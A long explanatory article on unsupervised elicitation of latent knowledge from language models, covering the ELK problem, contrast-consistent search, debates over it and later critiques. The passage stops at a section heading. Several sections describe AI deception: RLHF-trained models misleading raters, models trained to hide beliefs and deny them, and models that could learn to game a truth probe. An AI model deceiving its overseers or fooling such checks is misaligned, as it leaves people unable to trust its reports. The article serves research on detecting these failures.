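# The status and research strategy of unsupervised latent knowledge elicitation

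## What it means to find a model's knowledge without labels

Unsupervised latent knowledge elicitation is a branch of AI safety research that aims to extract knowledge from a language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) when nobody can supply the right answers. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds and can use internally, whether or not it appears in the model's outputs. "Unsupervised" means working without labels, that is, without examples that a person has already marked true or false. The field took its present shape in December 2022, when *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) described a way to sort true answers from false ones using only a model's internal states.

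Such methods are needed because a model's output can differ from its knowledge. One reason is that a base model, which has learned only to predict text, continues a passage the way a person probably would, and people write many falsehoods. As EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out, the most likely continuation of a sentence about a popular misconception may be the misconception.

Developers usually go on to train a base model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. This causes a different problem, because raters who cannot check an answer reward whatever looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that after such training, people approved of the model's outputs more often, though the outputs were not necessarily more correct, and accepted wrong ones more often than before. On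 question answering, evaluators marked more incorrect arguments as correct with complete confidence. Models that the researchers optimized against a less flawed reward misled people far less often, which points to the reward as the cause. Burns and colleagues expected this kind of problem. They attribute it to the training objective rather than the model's ability, so they think bigger models alone probably won't fix it.

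*Inside-Out* (2025) gives one measurement of how much knowledge language models have but don't express. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some function of its internal states ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of what it expresses outwardly. In all three models tested, the internal scores ranked answers more accurately than the external ones, by an average relative gap of 40%.

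### The problem as posed in 2021

The field takes its name from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes an imaginary vault, the SmartVault, in which an AI system guards a diamond. The system contains a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would like.

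Some of those actions are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The footage looks fine in either case, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must in some form represent the fact that the diamond will be gone. ARC asks how to extract that information from the predictor.

The obvious approach is to attach a second output to the predictor, a "reporter" that answers questions in words, and to train it on simple scenes where people are sure what happened. Two quite different reporters would pass that training:

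- The direct translator reads the predictor's own picture of the situation and puts it into human terms. It is the honest reporter. If the predictor has computed that the diamond is in a robber's bag, the answer is that the diamond has gone.
- The human simulator takes the predicted footage and the action sequence, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. If the camera shows a convincing fake, the answer is that the diamond is safe.

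The translator and the simulator give identical answers on scenes that people understand fully, so they have the same loss (the error score that training reduces) and the data do not favour the translator. If the people labelling the scenes make even occasional mistakes, the data favour the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

More careful data collection helps only partly. If a trusted operator stages break-ins designed to fool an observer and then labels them, a reporter that copies a typical observer will give wrong answers in training. A reporter that copies the best reasoning humans could do will still match the labels, because it checks every trick a human operator might think of. It will fail later, when a stronger AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows. Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample to each of several such refinements and conclude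 that training needs something besides a richer dataset to favour the translator.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets a deliberately strict standard, under which one plausible case of failure is enough to reject a strategy. A case counts as a failure only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong, as when it correctly predicts the image of a fake diamond but reports that the real one is in place. Borderline cases and philosophical puzzles about belief don't count.

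### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

Burns and colleagues treat the same problem as an empirical one and study it in existing models. They also drop the human-labelled training scenes and use the network's internal activations instead, reasoning that a method that never sees human judgements cannot copy them.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network then turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activations. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, so one can ask whether true statements tend to lie towards one side of that space and false statements towards the other. A linear probe tests this. It is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

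p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) denotes the activations on text x, the weights θ define a direction in the activation space, b is a constant, and σ is the squeezing function. Researchers normally fit θ and b to labelled examples. The 2022 method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), fits them without labels and leaves the language model unchanged.

Finding a model's knowledge without labels starts from contrast pairs, such as the question "Are cats mammals?" completed once with "Yes" and once with "No". The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. Only the difference in truth is of interest, but the difference in wording is likely to be larger in the activations.

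Normalization is meant to remove the effect of the wording on the activations. The researcher averages the activations of the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. In a made-up example where each activation is a single number, ending in "Yes" contributes +5 and ending in "No" contributes −5, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. The "Yes" texts then have values of 6 if true and 4 if false, and the "No" texts have values of −4 if true and −6 if false. If half the questions have the answer "Yes", the two averages are 5 and −5, so after subtraction every true text has a value of +1 and every false text has a value of −1.

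*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that, after the effect of wording is removed, the difference that stands out most in real activations need not be knowledge. Burns and colleagues add that there is a direction for a probe to find only if the model can judge the statement and does so while reading it.

### The loss

With labels gone, something else has to say what a good probe looks like. CCS relies on a logical property of truth: a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be. Write p⁺ for the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the probability it gives to the "No" text. The loss for one pair is

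(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

and training looks for the θ and b that make its average over all pairs as small as possible. The left-hand term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The right-hand term, for confidence, is zero when the smaller of them is zero.

Suppose the probe outputs (0.9, 0.2). The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. A probe that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every question is perfectly consistent, since the two numbers sum to one, but its confidence term is 0.5² = 0.25. This probe would be optimal if the loss had no confidence term. The consistency term is needed because a probe could otherwise minimize the loss by outputting (0, 0), which labels both answers false.

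To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For (0.9, 0.2) that gives 0.85, which one would read as "Yes".

One would be guessing, however, because the loss does not depend on which end of the direction means true. Swapping the outputs to (0.2, 0.9) leaves the loss at 0.05, and a probe that is right about everything and one that is wrong about everything both reach zero. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test questions and kept the better result, which requires knowing the right answers and guarantees at least 50% accuracy. In an appendix, they sketch a way to avoid this, but they did not use it in their evaluation. If two statements land in opposite groups, then "both are true" must be false and "at least one is true" must be true, so checking where the probe puts those compound statements would identify the groups.

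### What the method achieved in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks including sentiment, news topics, story endings and common sense, and with equal numbers of each answer. Their main comparison was zero-shot prompting, in which the model gets the question with no worked examples and the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability is taken. They calibrated this baseline by shifting its threshold until it gave each answer half the time. They also trained a supervised probe on the labels as a ceiling. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had already included nine of the ten datasets.

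| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The headline result was the four-point gain in the bottom row, but most of it came from T5. The average gain over the other four models was just under two points. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. A probe trained on one dataset often worked on quite different ones, which is some evidence that it had not just learned a quirk of a single task.

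The other result that drew attention was CCS's resistance to misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put several questions with absurd answers before the real one, such as an answer placing the 1992 Olympics on the moon. With UnifiedQA, this cut zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than it appears that a model can know something different from what it outputs. The prefix had little effect on most of the other models. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the drop may have come from the strangeness of the text rather than its falsehood. CCS also held up only on the activations of UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input. On those of the decoder, which produces the answer, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

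A less famous test in the same paper shows more clearly that activations can carry usable information that the outputs mostly lack, at least about whether a review is positive. Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words and gave it product reviews in a format where its outputs should mean little. Reading the answer off those outputs gave 71.6% accuracy, while CCS gave 93.7%. The models are small and old by today's standards, and none of the experiments involved a question that people could not answer themselves.

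### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Papers in this field use the same terms, "truth", "knowledge" and "honesty", but their goals differ, and a method that achieves one goal doesn't necessarily achieve another.

Some researchers want **better answers from a base model**. They measure success by accuracy on the task, whether or not the model "believes" the answer in any interesting sense. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reports a method without labels that is competitive with training on human labels at spotting common misconceptions, checking mathematics and judging which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. Judging helpfulness is hardly a matter of recovering a hidden fact. The four points that CCS gained over zero-shot prompting are also evidence of better answers.

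Others want to **read beliefs that a model does not state**, whether or not those beliefs are true. If a model has absorbed a misconception, a perfect method would report it and be marked wrong on a benchmark of truth. Testing such a method requires a model that demonstrably knows more than it usually says. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses existing Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer trains to censor certain political subjects. These models usually state falsehoods about the Tiananmen Square protests or Falun Gong but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge. Dropping the chat format and letting the models continue a text drew out more of this knowledge, as did including a few truthful examples in the prompt. None of the techniques tested eliminated the falsehoods entirely.

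**Catching a model that lies** requires still more. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it to be false. A model trained to say the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it by reflex, and in neither case is it lying. Burns and colleagues hoped that CCS might one day be used to detect lies but did not test it on models that lie.

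Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that reveal a belief in their written reasoning and then deny it in their answers. One of them reasons that the user is female, chooses feminine endings when it translates her sentence into French, and then tells her that it has no information about her gender. Three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On the models trained to lie, they scored between 0.50 and 0.65. A detector that reads the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected these models because their reasoning reveals their lies. Testing is partly circular, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test a detector only on lies that some other method can expose.

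## The original argument for avoiding human labels

Much of the interest in CCS came from an argument about future models rather than from its accuracy on the models of 2022. Collin Burns made the argument that December in a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. He wrote that people will not be able to supervise a model that knows more than they do, but that a method without labels does not need their supervision. He thought models probably represent whether a statement is true, because doing so helps them predict text, and that a method can search for this representation using the logical rules that truth obeys. Burns called the post a rough sketch and said he often changed his mind. He also set aside models that try to obscure what they represent.

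### When people can no longer check the answers

Burns imagines "GPT-n", a distant successor to the language model GPT-3. Suppose its developers train it to predict news articles from their publication dates, and it becomes very good at predicting articles from the future. In an important sense, it would know more about the world than any person does, but nobody knows how to get that knowledge out.

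With RLHF, an obvious approach, developers lose much of what the model knows if they allow only claims that raters can assess, and they let false claims through if they allow others. Burns and colleagues describe a worse case, in which training teaches a model to lie about its own bad behaviour to the raters who are supposed to check it, because they would disapprove of that behaviour.

In 2022 the evidence for this was indirect. Researchers had shown that models repeat common misconceptions, but the claim about raters was mostly inferred from how the training works. Burns himself thought human feedback was more or less sufficient for GPT-3, which was at most as capable as a person. Experiments showing that RLHF raised approval without necessarily making answers more correct came only in 2024.

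### Why results might carry over to stronger models

Burns was dissatisfied with much of the existing research on making AI safe. He worried that the theoretical work was either ungrounded or intractable, and that many experiments on current models would reveal little about stronger ones, because they relied on human feedback that would stop working as models improved.

A method without labels offered a way around this problem. CCS follows the same procedure even when the questions are too hard for people to answer. Burns concluded that success on questions people can check is some evidence of success on questions they can't, but he had no experiment to support this inference.

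He also pointed out its main weakness, which is that the model may change even if the procedure stays the same. He guessed that the language models of 2022 represented only something like "what a human would say is true", while a much stronger model might also represent its own, different view. A probe that does well on those models may have found only human opinion, and it could go on finding that in GPT-n. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), had a similar reservation, because language models learn from text written at a human level.

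Avoiding human labels helps, but less than it first appears to, because a probe can still find a human simulator if the model has learned one from its training text.

This is also why Burns used "unsupervised" in a strict sense that excludes asking a base model a question, even though that requires no labels either.

One commenter thought "contrastive" would describe the method better than "unsupervised", because somebody has to supply pairs of texts known to differ in truth. Yes-or-no questions provide such pairs automatically, but with open-ended questions, finding them could be as hard as labelling. Burns replied that yes-or-no questions capture the core of the problem. A developer could, for instance, have a model write many answers to an open-ended question and use a method like CCS to discard the false ones.

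### Why a model would represent truth

Burns expected models to represent truth because doing so helps them predict text. If a passage has been accurate so far, the rest will probably be accurate too, so a model that represents accuracy can better predict what comes next. Language models had already learned to represent the sentiment of a text, presumably for the same reason.

He also expected the representation to be simple, because many other representations are. In word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". Vision models trained without labels represent photographs so that a linear probe can sort them into categories with high accuracy. These examples make a truth direction plausible, but none of them is about truth.

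The supervised probe's accuracy means that a linear boundary separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, at least on questions that people can answer. The experiments with CCS gave more direct evidence of how prominent the direction separating them is. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon product reviews alone and tested it across the datasets, it averaged 71.8%, slightly more than when they trained it on each dataset separately. CCS could often do well with very little data, sometimes with a single contrast pair, though results varied a lot between datasets. Because the direction was so easy to find, it is probably prominent.

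For questions beyond human knowledge, Burns relied on a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt contained questions that GPT-n could answer but no person could, each followed by its correct answer. A good enough predictor should answer the next question correctly. To do that, it has to work out that the text comes from a truthful and extremely knowledgeable source, which makes it useful to represent whether an answer is true.

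One way this could fail is that GPT-n might have superhuman knowledge that it never connects to sentences, much as DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero has concepts of its games that are unrelated to language. Burns took this worry seriously but thought the right prompt or a change in training would address it. He expected getting a model to consider whether a statement is true to be much easier than getting it to say whether it is.

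A commenter raised the other possibility, that a predictor needs only the worldview of generally accurate authors, including any errors they all share. Burns agreed that this was probably right by default in many settings, but he expected truth itself to improve prediction in some others, such as his prompt full of correct answers to superhuman questions.

This seems the least secure part of the argument. On a question that people can answer, the truth and the view of well-informed people are the same, so Burns and colleagues could not tell the two apart with any of the datasets they used. Burns acknowledged that the paper did not show that future models will represent truth in a simple way when humans don't know the answer, or that anyone can separate what a model believes from what a human would say.

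### Looking for truth by its logic

Even if a model represents truth, researchers still have to find that representation among all the others. Burns argued that truth has a structure that few other features share, an assumption that critics soon attacked. CCS uses only the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, though Burns and colleagues suggested adding more rules.

CCS's accuracy shows that researchers can find a direction correlated with truth without labels, but it is weaker evidence that this success depends on the logical rule. Burns and colleagues also tried two methods that sort the differences between paired activations into two groups, without requiring probabilities to sum to one. These methods averaged 70.1% and 70.2% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Burns's account of developing CCS fits with this. He first got results with a version of this sorting,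 and only later came to interpret what it was doing in terms of consistency.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano liked the paper and thought the research should continue, but in the comments on the post he disputed the importance of avoiding labels. He believed the deciding question was how simply a model represents truth.

If truth is a single direction in the activations, reading it off is much simpler than working out which answer will look true to a person. Ordinary supervised training that favours simple solutions would probably find it too. In the ELK report's terms, training would favour the direct translator because it is simpler than the human simulator. If the representation is complicated, an unsupervised search is likely to miss it as well, so both kinds of method depend on much the same assumption. Christiano wasn't very worried about other features that resemble truth, because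 he thought stricter consistency checks would rule out most of them if truth had a very simple representation.

He doubted that a model with knowledge beyond ours would represent the truth of English sentences so simply. The difficult claim is that decoding this representation is simpler than using the same knowledge to produce whatever answer scores best in training, not just that the model "represents" truth in some sense. He still thought this claim was more likely than not to hold, at least for some time after models pass human level, and called testing it a key priority.

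Christiano thought labels and consistency should be used together, since adding whatever labels are available can only make a method more likely to work. But if the method performs well only with labels, the researcher should suspect that the probe has overfit, learning to reproduce the labels rather than extract the model's knowledge. On this view, unsupervised methods are mostly useful for validation. Researchers could train a probe on consistency and check it against labels, or train it on labels and check whether it is consistent. He didn't know which was better and suggested exploring both.

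Christiano was also more cautious about the results. Matching zero-shot prompting didn't surprise him, because a model about to give an answer presumably has something close to it in its activations. A probe has to outperform the model's output to show that it has found more than that output. He estimated that CCS closed about half the gap between zero-shot prompting and the supervised probe.

The published averages are less favourable than that. Against the calibrated baseline, CCS closed 4 points of a 16.5-point gap, or 24%. Against uncalibrated zero-shot prompting, which scored only 62.8%, it closed 8.4 points of a 20.9-point gap, or 40%. T5 was the only model for which CCS closed about half of the calibrated gap.

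The remaining gap is hard to interpret. If the supervised probe simply gave the model's honest answers, CCS would be missing most of what it was meant to find, and Christiano wrote that even his more generous figure would then look like a negative result. But a probe trained on labels also learns how the task defines them, such as where the line falls between a positive and a negative review, so some of the gap may come from this rather than from knowledge that CCS failed to find.

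### Burns's answer

Burns accepted much of this, including the point that unsupervised methods are mostly helpful for validation, but he couldn't see how consistency would work as the check. He thought that if a probe trained on labels was consistent in the cases people can test, this would add little information.

Burns disagreed that unsupervised methods always require a simple representation. Sorting activations into groups does, but his broader plan was to list enough properties of truth that only truth has all of them, and he didn't think human oversight would help much with that. The probe also doesn't have to be linear. In preliminary experiments, a small neural network performed about as well as the linear probe, though less reliably.

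Burns and Christiano did not differ much on how likely future models were to represent truth in a usable way. Burns put the chance at 75–80%, most of which depended on the possibility of prompting or training the model to do so, and guessed that Christiano's figure was perhaps 60%. Burns thought future models would represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment. He also remained more surprised by the results than Christiano was. He would have expected the activations to contain something like the model's answer, but not that it could be found without labels.

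A different objection came from a commenter who worried that a method relying on incidental properties of neural networks would stop working if models were optimized against it. If developers rewarded a model whenever the probe gave a favorable reading, the model could learn to produce favorable readings without being honest. Burns agreed that his proposal was not robust enough for that use, but argued that even a probe that nobody trains against would be very useful, because it could give people something like a truthful oracle.

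### Early excitement and its correction

The paper came out at a good time, a year after the ELK report, which had already drawn many people to the problem. In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposed solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. When users of LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, voted on the best posts of 2021, the announcement of the report came fourth, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. The worst-case problem in the report had no solution, and the paper offered a short formula that ran on real models.

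According to a later review by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, OpenAI's alignment team was very excited about the paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, called it "Very Dignified Work!". A commenter on Chan's review suggested that, besides the timing, the paper was well received because research on model internals was fashionable and because CCS expressed "truth" mathematically in a clear way that people wanted to see succeed.

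Some readers had reservations from the start. One pointed out that even with a four-point gain, CCS was wrong on 29% of questions, far too many to rely on its answer about whether an AI system is dangerous. The same reader thought plain zero-shot prompting might be too weak a baseline, since a prompt telling the model to answer correctly could score higher. The reader also objected to scoring CCS against the right answers, which may differ from what the model believes. In March 2023, Fabien Roger wrote in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that the research direction was promising but that people "often got a bit carried away" with their conclusions from the experiments.

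Chan wrote his review in January 2024, when LessWrong users were reviewing posts from 2022. He noted that this was not his area and that he had spent about eight hours on the review, half of them rereading. He had expected CCS to fail and gave Burns considerable credit for trying a simple idea on real models when others were sceptical. He also thought the paper had introduced many more people to the idea of finding knowledge without labels.

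He was much less favourable about the method. He called the results "somewhat overstated" and thought plain CCS did not look like a particularly promising way to get knowledge out of language models. In his view, it did not reliably find truth, and its accuracy probably came from the contrast pairs rather than the loss. He also thought that using the test answers to choose each probe's orientation weakens the claim to use no labels. He wrote that a fairer comparison would lower the headline figures significantly, but he believed from other people's reports that the results would generally hold up.

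People had mainly overrated the measurements, then. A commenter on the review said this happened because people misunderstood what Burns and colleagues had done and why it worked, and expected it to work in many cases where it doesn't. The commenter thought the ideas in Burns's post were good and had held up, but would have spread much less if people had read the results correctly. Chan also preferred the post to the paper, because Burns had been more careful in the post about what the experiments did and did not show.

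Neither of them claimed that later work had confirmed Burns's premises. Chan guessed that language models contain no real "truth" vector, and that linear probes would therefore probably fail in the ELK report's worst case. He thought the probes might still work in the average case, and that only experiments could show how closely any direction inside a model matches the truth.

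## The case for abandoning consistency-based search

Some of the strongest criticism of CCS came from researchers who had hoped to use it. A team at Google spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector that would compare a model's claims with the knowledge CCS extracted from it. The team then published *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023), which argues that consistency does not single out truth, so a search based on it returns the most salient feature, meaning the one the model's activations represent most prominently on a given dataset. Nothing ensures that this feature will be truth on the questions that matter.

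In a post accompanying the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reported a poll of five team members. The five were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with any plan for making AI safe, and about 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency-based methods in general.

### Any yes-or-no feature can reach the lowest loss

Burns and colleagues built the CCS loss on the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. The first theorem in "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" shows that this rule does not exclude any way of dividing the questions into two groups. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe can output p⁺ = h for the "Yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" text. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers are the values of h.

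Four questions are enough to see why. Let h be 1 if a question is about an animal.

| Question | Correct answer | h | p⁺ | p⁻ | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Is the Sun a planet? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

In every row, the two outputs sum to one, so the consistency term is zero. The smaller output is zero, so the confidence term is also zero. The loss cannot be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss, yet this one gets two of the four questions wrong. A probe for any of the 16 ways to assign "Yes" or "No" to the four questions, including the correct one, would also have a loss of zero.

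The general proof uses the same calculation. The consistency term is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))², which is always zero, and the confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is zero because h is either 0 or 1. A real probe can only approach this minimum, because its squeezing function never outputs exactly 0 or 1.

The second theorem covers probes with a higher loss. For any probe and any other set of answers to the questions, there is a new probe that gives exactly those other answers at the same loss. The new probe keeps the original outputs on questions where the two sets of answers agree. Where they disagree, it subtracts both outputs from one, which turns (0.9, 0.2), read as "Yes", into (0.1, 0.8), read as "No".

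Farquhar and colleagues prove this for a corrected loss, because the original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. With the correction, both pairs of outputs in the example have a loss of 0.02. The original loss has the same weakness if one swaps the two outputs instead.

Many probes that don't track truth score as well on the CCS loss as one that does, so a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found knowledge. If CCS works, it is because training happens to settle on a probe for truth. That depends on the model, the prompt and the optimization procedure, and there is no reason to expect it from the loss alone.

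### Why the search finds salient features

Scott Emmons had already argued in May 2023 that CCS performs well because of its contrast pairs rather than its loss. He pointed to the two sorting methods that Burns and colleagues had tried, which were almost as accurate as CCS without using its loss. One of them takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which those differences vary most, and divides the questions according to which side they fall on.

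This similarity has a mathematical explanation, which *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* sets out. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. After normalization, X and Y each average zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E denotes the average over all pairs. The terms E[X²] and E[Y²] are large if the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The term −2E[XY] is positive if the two texts in a pair tend to lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high variance will therefore tend to have a low CCS loss, whether or not it has anything to do with truth.

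Experiments support this. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. On their main model, a simple method of sorting points into groups (k-means) was about as accurate as CCS and varied much less between runs. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues obtained a very similar probe from a different loss, and adjusting that loss seemed to make the probe more accurate than CCS.

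Farquhar and colleagues planted features in the text to see which ones the methods would pick. Their main model was Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and they trained each CCS probe from 50 random starting points. In one experiment on whether film reviews were positive or negative, they added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the end of both texts in the other half.

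The unsupervised methods classified the sentiment of the original reviews well, but adding the extra words reduced their accuracy to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. Supervised probes still classified sentiment well, so that information was still in the activations, although it was no longer the most prominent feature.

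### How a word shared by both texts can pass the test

A commenter on the post was confused by this result, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give the two texts equal probabilities, which is inconsistent and should produce a high loss.

One of the researchers replied that the probe detects a combination of the added word and the answer. Suppose one of the numbers in the activations is +1 for texts that end in "positive. Banana" or "negative. Shed", and −1 for texts that end in "negative. Banana" or "positive. Shed". Half of the "positive" texts then have +1 and half have −1, so their average is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. The two texts in each pair have opposite values, so a probe that uses this number gives perfectly consistent answers, and it calls every Banana review positive and every Shed review negative.

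This explanation requires models to represent such combinations in a simple way. The commenter said this would be shocking as a general claim about current models. The researcher had seen the pattern in visualizations that the team left out of the paper, but said it was speculation that the pattern occurs more widely. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* cites a 2024 post by Sam Marks as evidence that models do represent such combinations.

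### Opinions as distractions

Because "Banana" would not appear in a real dataset, Farquhar and colleagues also ran a more natural experiment. They described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and added a sentence to each review giving her opinion of it, which was chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict the review's sentiment.

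One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and for T5, one of the models that Burns and colleagues had used. The researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similar result with a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions.

The experiment shows that the methods missed the intended feature, but not that they found a representation of Alice's beliefs. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and once in the answer, and the researchers point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the two words match.

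In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's attitude without giving her opinion on the question. The task was to choose the topic of a short text. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave wrong answers about companies, as Alice would have, but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly still answered correctly.

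This experiment comes closest to the human simulator problem, but its evidence is the weakest. Of the three models, only Chinchilla gave a clear result. Probes on plain T5 seemed mostly to learn whether a text was about a company, and probes on instruction-trained T5 stayed accurate throughout. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports failing to replicate the effect on three other models, where CCS remained highly accurate.

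### When truth is not the most salient feature

People may not notice distractions already in their questions, even though they would not add them deliberately. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every question happens to begin with either "What" or "Why". A conceptual mistake in how people word their questions could also create a prominent feature, and the people who made the mistake would be the least likely to spot it.

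Even a prompt without a planted feature may not make truth salient. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Results were poor when the prompt simply asked Chinchilla whether an answer was true. Accuracy rose when the prompt began by saying that a Professor Smith had been instructed to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. The instructions also helped without the professor, so the character was not essential.

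The paper argues that this shouldn't matter if the methods detect knowledge. That argument is slightly too strong, because the instructions might change whether the model works out the truth of an answer while reading it, and Burns had expected to need the right prompt. But a similar experiment in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* makes this explanation less likely, at least for Mistral-7B. The longer prompt raised CCS's accuracy from 66% to 76% and PCA's from 66% to 79%, while the supervised probe scored 81% with either prompt. The information was therefore about equally available in both cases, but the longer prompt made it easier for an unsupervised method to find.

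The proportion of "Yes" and "No" answers also affects salience. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues always trained on datasets with equal numbers of each. This balance helps to keep truth salient. In the made-up example used earlier to explain normalization, being true adds 1 to a text's activation and being false subtracts 1. With equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" questions, the difference between the two texts in a pair is +2 or −2 after normalization, which gives a variance of 4. If 90% of the questions have the answer "Yes", normalization subtracts much of the effect of truth along with the effect of the wording, and the variance drops to 1.44. An unrelated feature that was less prominent than truth could then become more prominent.

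Someone using the method on questions that nobody can answer would not know how balanced the answers were. For many important questions, such as whether a plan contains a hidden danger, the right answer may nearly always be the same.

The search sometimes fails even without a planted feature or an unusual prompt. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes on statements, including negated ones, and found that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth. Lawrence Chan's review of the original paper suggests that some of these probes may have been detecting which of the two answers a text contained, a difference that normalization was supposed to remove.

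### An attempted repair

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* also proposes a way to stop such distractions from misleading a probe. Its method, cluster normalization, groups similar questions, then normalizes each group separately.

To form the groups, it averages the activations of the two texts in each pair. Because one text is true and the other false, the effect of truth should roughly cancel out, while anything the texts share, such as the word "Banana", remains. A clustering algorithm can then separate the Banana pairs from the Shed pairs without being told about either word. Within the Banana group, every "positive" text has +1 for the combination described above, so subtracting the group's average leaves zero. This removes the distraction and should preserve the difference between true and false texts.

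The researchers tested this on six models. The results for Mistral-7B, with the PCA method alongside CCS, were:

| Distraction | CCS | CCS, cluster-normalized | PCA | PCA, cluster-normalized | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Random words lowered accuracy relative to the supervised probe, and cluster normalization recovered more than half of that loss. When the distraction was Alice's opinion, it helped CCS a lot but made almost no difference to PCA. Alice's opinion also had a weaker effect under ordinary normalization than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral-7B, few CCS probes learned her opinion, though most still failed to classify the reviews. On the other models, her opinion often interfered, but less than in the original report.

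Cluster normalization did not reduce sensitivity to the prompt. It changed accuracy on each version of the misconceptions task by at most one percentage point. The researchers had expected this, because there was no separate distraction to remove. They state that the method cannot distinguish what a model knows from what the model represents some character as knowing.

Normalizing the groups separately also works best when the distraction is unrelated to the right answer, as in these experiments. If Alice were usually right, most of the reviews in each group would have the same sentiment, and the normalization would remove much of the truth along with her opinion. ELK researchers worry most about this case, in which a knowledgeable character's views mostly coincide with the truth.

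### How far the evidence supports giving up

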